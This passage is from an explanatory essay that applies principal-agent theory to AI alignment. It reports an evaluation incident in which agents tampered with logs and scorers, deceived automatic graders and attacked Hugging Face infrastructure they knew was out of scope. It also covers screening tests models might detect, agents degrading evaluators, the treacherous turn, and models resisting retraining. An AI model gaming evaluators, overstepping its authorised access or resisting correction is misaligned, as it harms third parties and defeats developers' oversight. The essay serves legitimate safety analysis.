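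The agents' treatment of one another fits the analogy less well. Some risked ruining their own tasks by volunteering for experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this. The recruiters often chose agents with little budget left, or agents whose scores already seemed lost, so the volunteers may have had little to lose. But that doesn't explain why they helped at all. Wijk and colleagues mention a general inclination to help peers, and OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training in which models were supposed to collaborate.

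The investigators had only six days on site and relied on AI models, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the figures are approximate. The claims about training come from OpenAI alone.

### When the agent's type is the problem

OpenAI ran these agents in an evaluation, which measures a model without updating it. No reward depended on the score, but the agents pursued it for days. Whatever habit or aim training had instilled persisted after the rewards stopped.

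Economists would call this a problem of hidden type, as with insurance customers who already expect to fall ill. The principal has to find out what the agent is like, and a stronger reward may not help. Suppose one policy tries to do what its users want and another tries to get high scores. If both give the same answers throughout training, they earn the same reward, however strong it is. To tell them apart, the trainer needs a situation in which they behave differently.

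Economists study such situations as signaling and screening. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Michael Spence's 1973 model, in which an employer can see an applicant's education but not their ability. Suppose educated applicants earn 100 and others earn 60, and education costs able applicants 30 and less able ones 50. Able applicants get educated because they keep 70 instead of 60, while less able ones don't because they would keep only 50. The employer can then tell the two types apart by their education, provided the difference in its cost to them is large enough.

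A test of a model must likewise be harder for a badly aligned policy to pass, or require it to give up more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest watching how willingly a system seeks human input, because a misaligned system loses more by being corrected. But they point out that such a system could ask for help only on matters where it already agrees with people.

Hadfield and Koh cite work from 2024 on using a model's imperfect memory to screen for alignment. To see why this might work, suppose a model faces nine tests and one real task, can't tell them apart and doesn't remember the earlier ones. Its developer discards it if it misbehaves in any test. If it misbehaves half the time, it has a 1 in 512 chance of passing all nine tests. If it misbehaves one time in ten, it has a 39% chance of passing, but only a 10% chance of misbehaving in the real task. The tests therefore either catch the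 bad policy or limit the harm it does.

As with random audits, this works only if the model can't tell when it is being checked. The agents in the July test, ExploitGym, knew they were facing a scorer. Another approach is to vary what the model believes about its evaluator. Højmark and colleagues did this with two copies of o3, in what economists would call a test of type.

Economic screening often relies on a menu, such as a set of insurance contracts, from which each type of agent picks the one that suits it. A policy doesn't choose its training reward, so the menu has no obvious counterpart in training. Tests and selection among candidate models carry over more easily.

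### What fills the gaps in a reward

Even a principal with an ordinary agent can't write a contract for every case. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards have gaps for many of the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, adding detail takes effort, and current methods can't learn some of the rewards designers would like to use. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

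People manage with incomplete contracts because much of the agreement lies outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a worker who are both rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, since its reward covers only boxes. The worker's contract doesn't cover vases either, but she walks around it because she expects that a court, her employer or her own conscience would treat breaking it as wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need a similar source of norms outside the reward. They don't propose building in a fixed list of norms, because the right action varies. For example, nobody may care about the vase if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

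Unlike their 2018 robot, a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about what people consider acceptable, so it can probably work out what to do about the vase. But the worker also has a reason to act on what she knows, whereas a model can know an implied term and give it too little weight. According to Wijk and colleagues, the July agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, and most joined anyway.

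Developers can supply some of that weight. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and other software used in its products. Those prompts encourage models to stay within bounds, so a general instruction may cover cases that the rewards did not. OpenAI has not published an independent check of this result, and the test resembled the incident OpenAI had just studied.

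Courts could also fill gaps after the fact, but Hadfield and Koh note that legal institutions were built for people. AI agents have no established system of identity, registration or records. If the law held a registered person responsible for each agent, it would face the problem of unawareness again, because few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control. If AI agents could be sued themselves, they would need assets for a court to seize, or they would have nothing to lose, like the agent with limited liability.

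An employer needs a worker's consent to change a contract, but a developer can retrain a model without its consent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that this advantage may not last. A system capable enough to resist a new reward might have to be "bought out" of the old one, so the first reward would affect how hard the system is to correct.

### From gaming the measure to attacking the evaluator

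In most of the economic models so far, the measure is fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to degrade the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work too complex for the evaluator to judge. They call ordinary gaming the Goodhart regime and this degradation the Campbell regime, after two scholars who wrote about corrupted measures.

The idea depends on diminishing returns. Suppose an agent has a budget of $B$ units. Spending $e$ units on honest work adds $2\sqrt e$ to its score, and each unit spent on degrading the evaluation adds 0.25. The first units of work add much more than 0.25 each, so a weak agent, with a small budget, spends all of it on work. Beyond 16 units, each further unit of work adds less than 0.25, so a stronger agent spends the rest of its budget on degrading the evaluation. Suppose also that the principal values the work at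 $2\sqrt e$ and loses 0.05 for each unit of degradation.

| Agent's budget | Spent on work | Spent on degrading the evaluation | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 49 | 16 | 33 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 16 | 84 | 3.8 |

Beyond a budget of 16, a more capable agent is worth less to the principal. Wang and Huang call this a capability trap and connect it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. In their version, the agent's goal stays the same and only its budget grows.

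The threshold is a conjecture, and its proof is admittedly incomplete. It also depends on an assumption that is not defended for all cases: the first unit of effort spent degrading the evaluator has a limited payoff, while the first unit of work has an unlimited one. If degradation instead adds $\sqrt m$ for $m$ units, the agent spends a fifth of its budget on it at every level of capability, and there is no threshold. If evaluators are harder to degrade, so that each unit adds 0.05, the threshold moves from 16 to 400. A developer can therefore delay the switch by making the evaluator more robust.

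The July incident supports part of the conjecture. Much of the agents' joint effort before the attack went into altering their targets, their logs or the scoring process. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, but the alterations were all small tests, and the agents never found a general way to get past the scorer. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different logs. Both found that the agents were trying to deceive automatic scorers, and both found little or no sign that they were trying to deceive people.

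Capability alone doesn't explain when the agents tampered. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from the set that no model had solved. Honest work on an impossible task earns no reward, so tampering is the better use of effort even for an agent with a small budget. Agents with larger reasoning budgets did join the message board more often, as the conjecture suggests, but longer runs also gave them more time to find it. To separate these explanations, researchers could give models of different capability the same solvable tasks and measure how much effort each puts into tampering with the evaluator.

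### The case for using the theory more

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that researchers should apply agency theory more widely. They consider systems in which a supervisor model delegates subtasks to other models. The supervisor can't see everything in their context windows and may not see their reasoning. If those models also have goals of their own, the system meets the two conditions for a principal–agent problem. Researchers have recently coined terms such as "covert subversion" for scheming, the secret pursuit of such goals, but Rauba and colleagues say economists already have concepts for this behavior and have studied remedies.

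Principal-agent theory is more helpful for diagnosing problems with trained models than for fixing them. Its distinction between hidden actions, which call for monitoring, and hidden types, which call for screening, would help a developer decide whether to change the reward or test the model. The remedies carry over less well. A mine owner can pay a worker a bonus for finding gold, but a developer first has to find out what, if anything, a model wants. Mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules for self-interested agents, also requires the designer to specify the possible outcomes, so it doesn't solve the problem of outcomes the designer hasn't thought of.

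Carlier and Davidson partly agree. They expect new agency models to help estimate the rents that AI systems could earn, and deny only that existing models can rule out a catastrophe. Screening may be useful even when the designer can't foresee the harmful action. The July models rarely gave up on a task and hardly tried to hide from people. If OpenAI had given them deliberately impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment, it would probably have seen them cheat before any other company was at risk.
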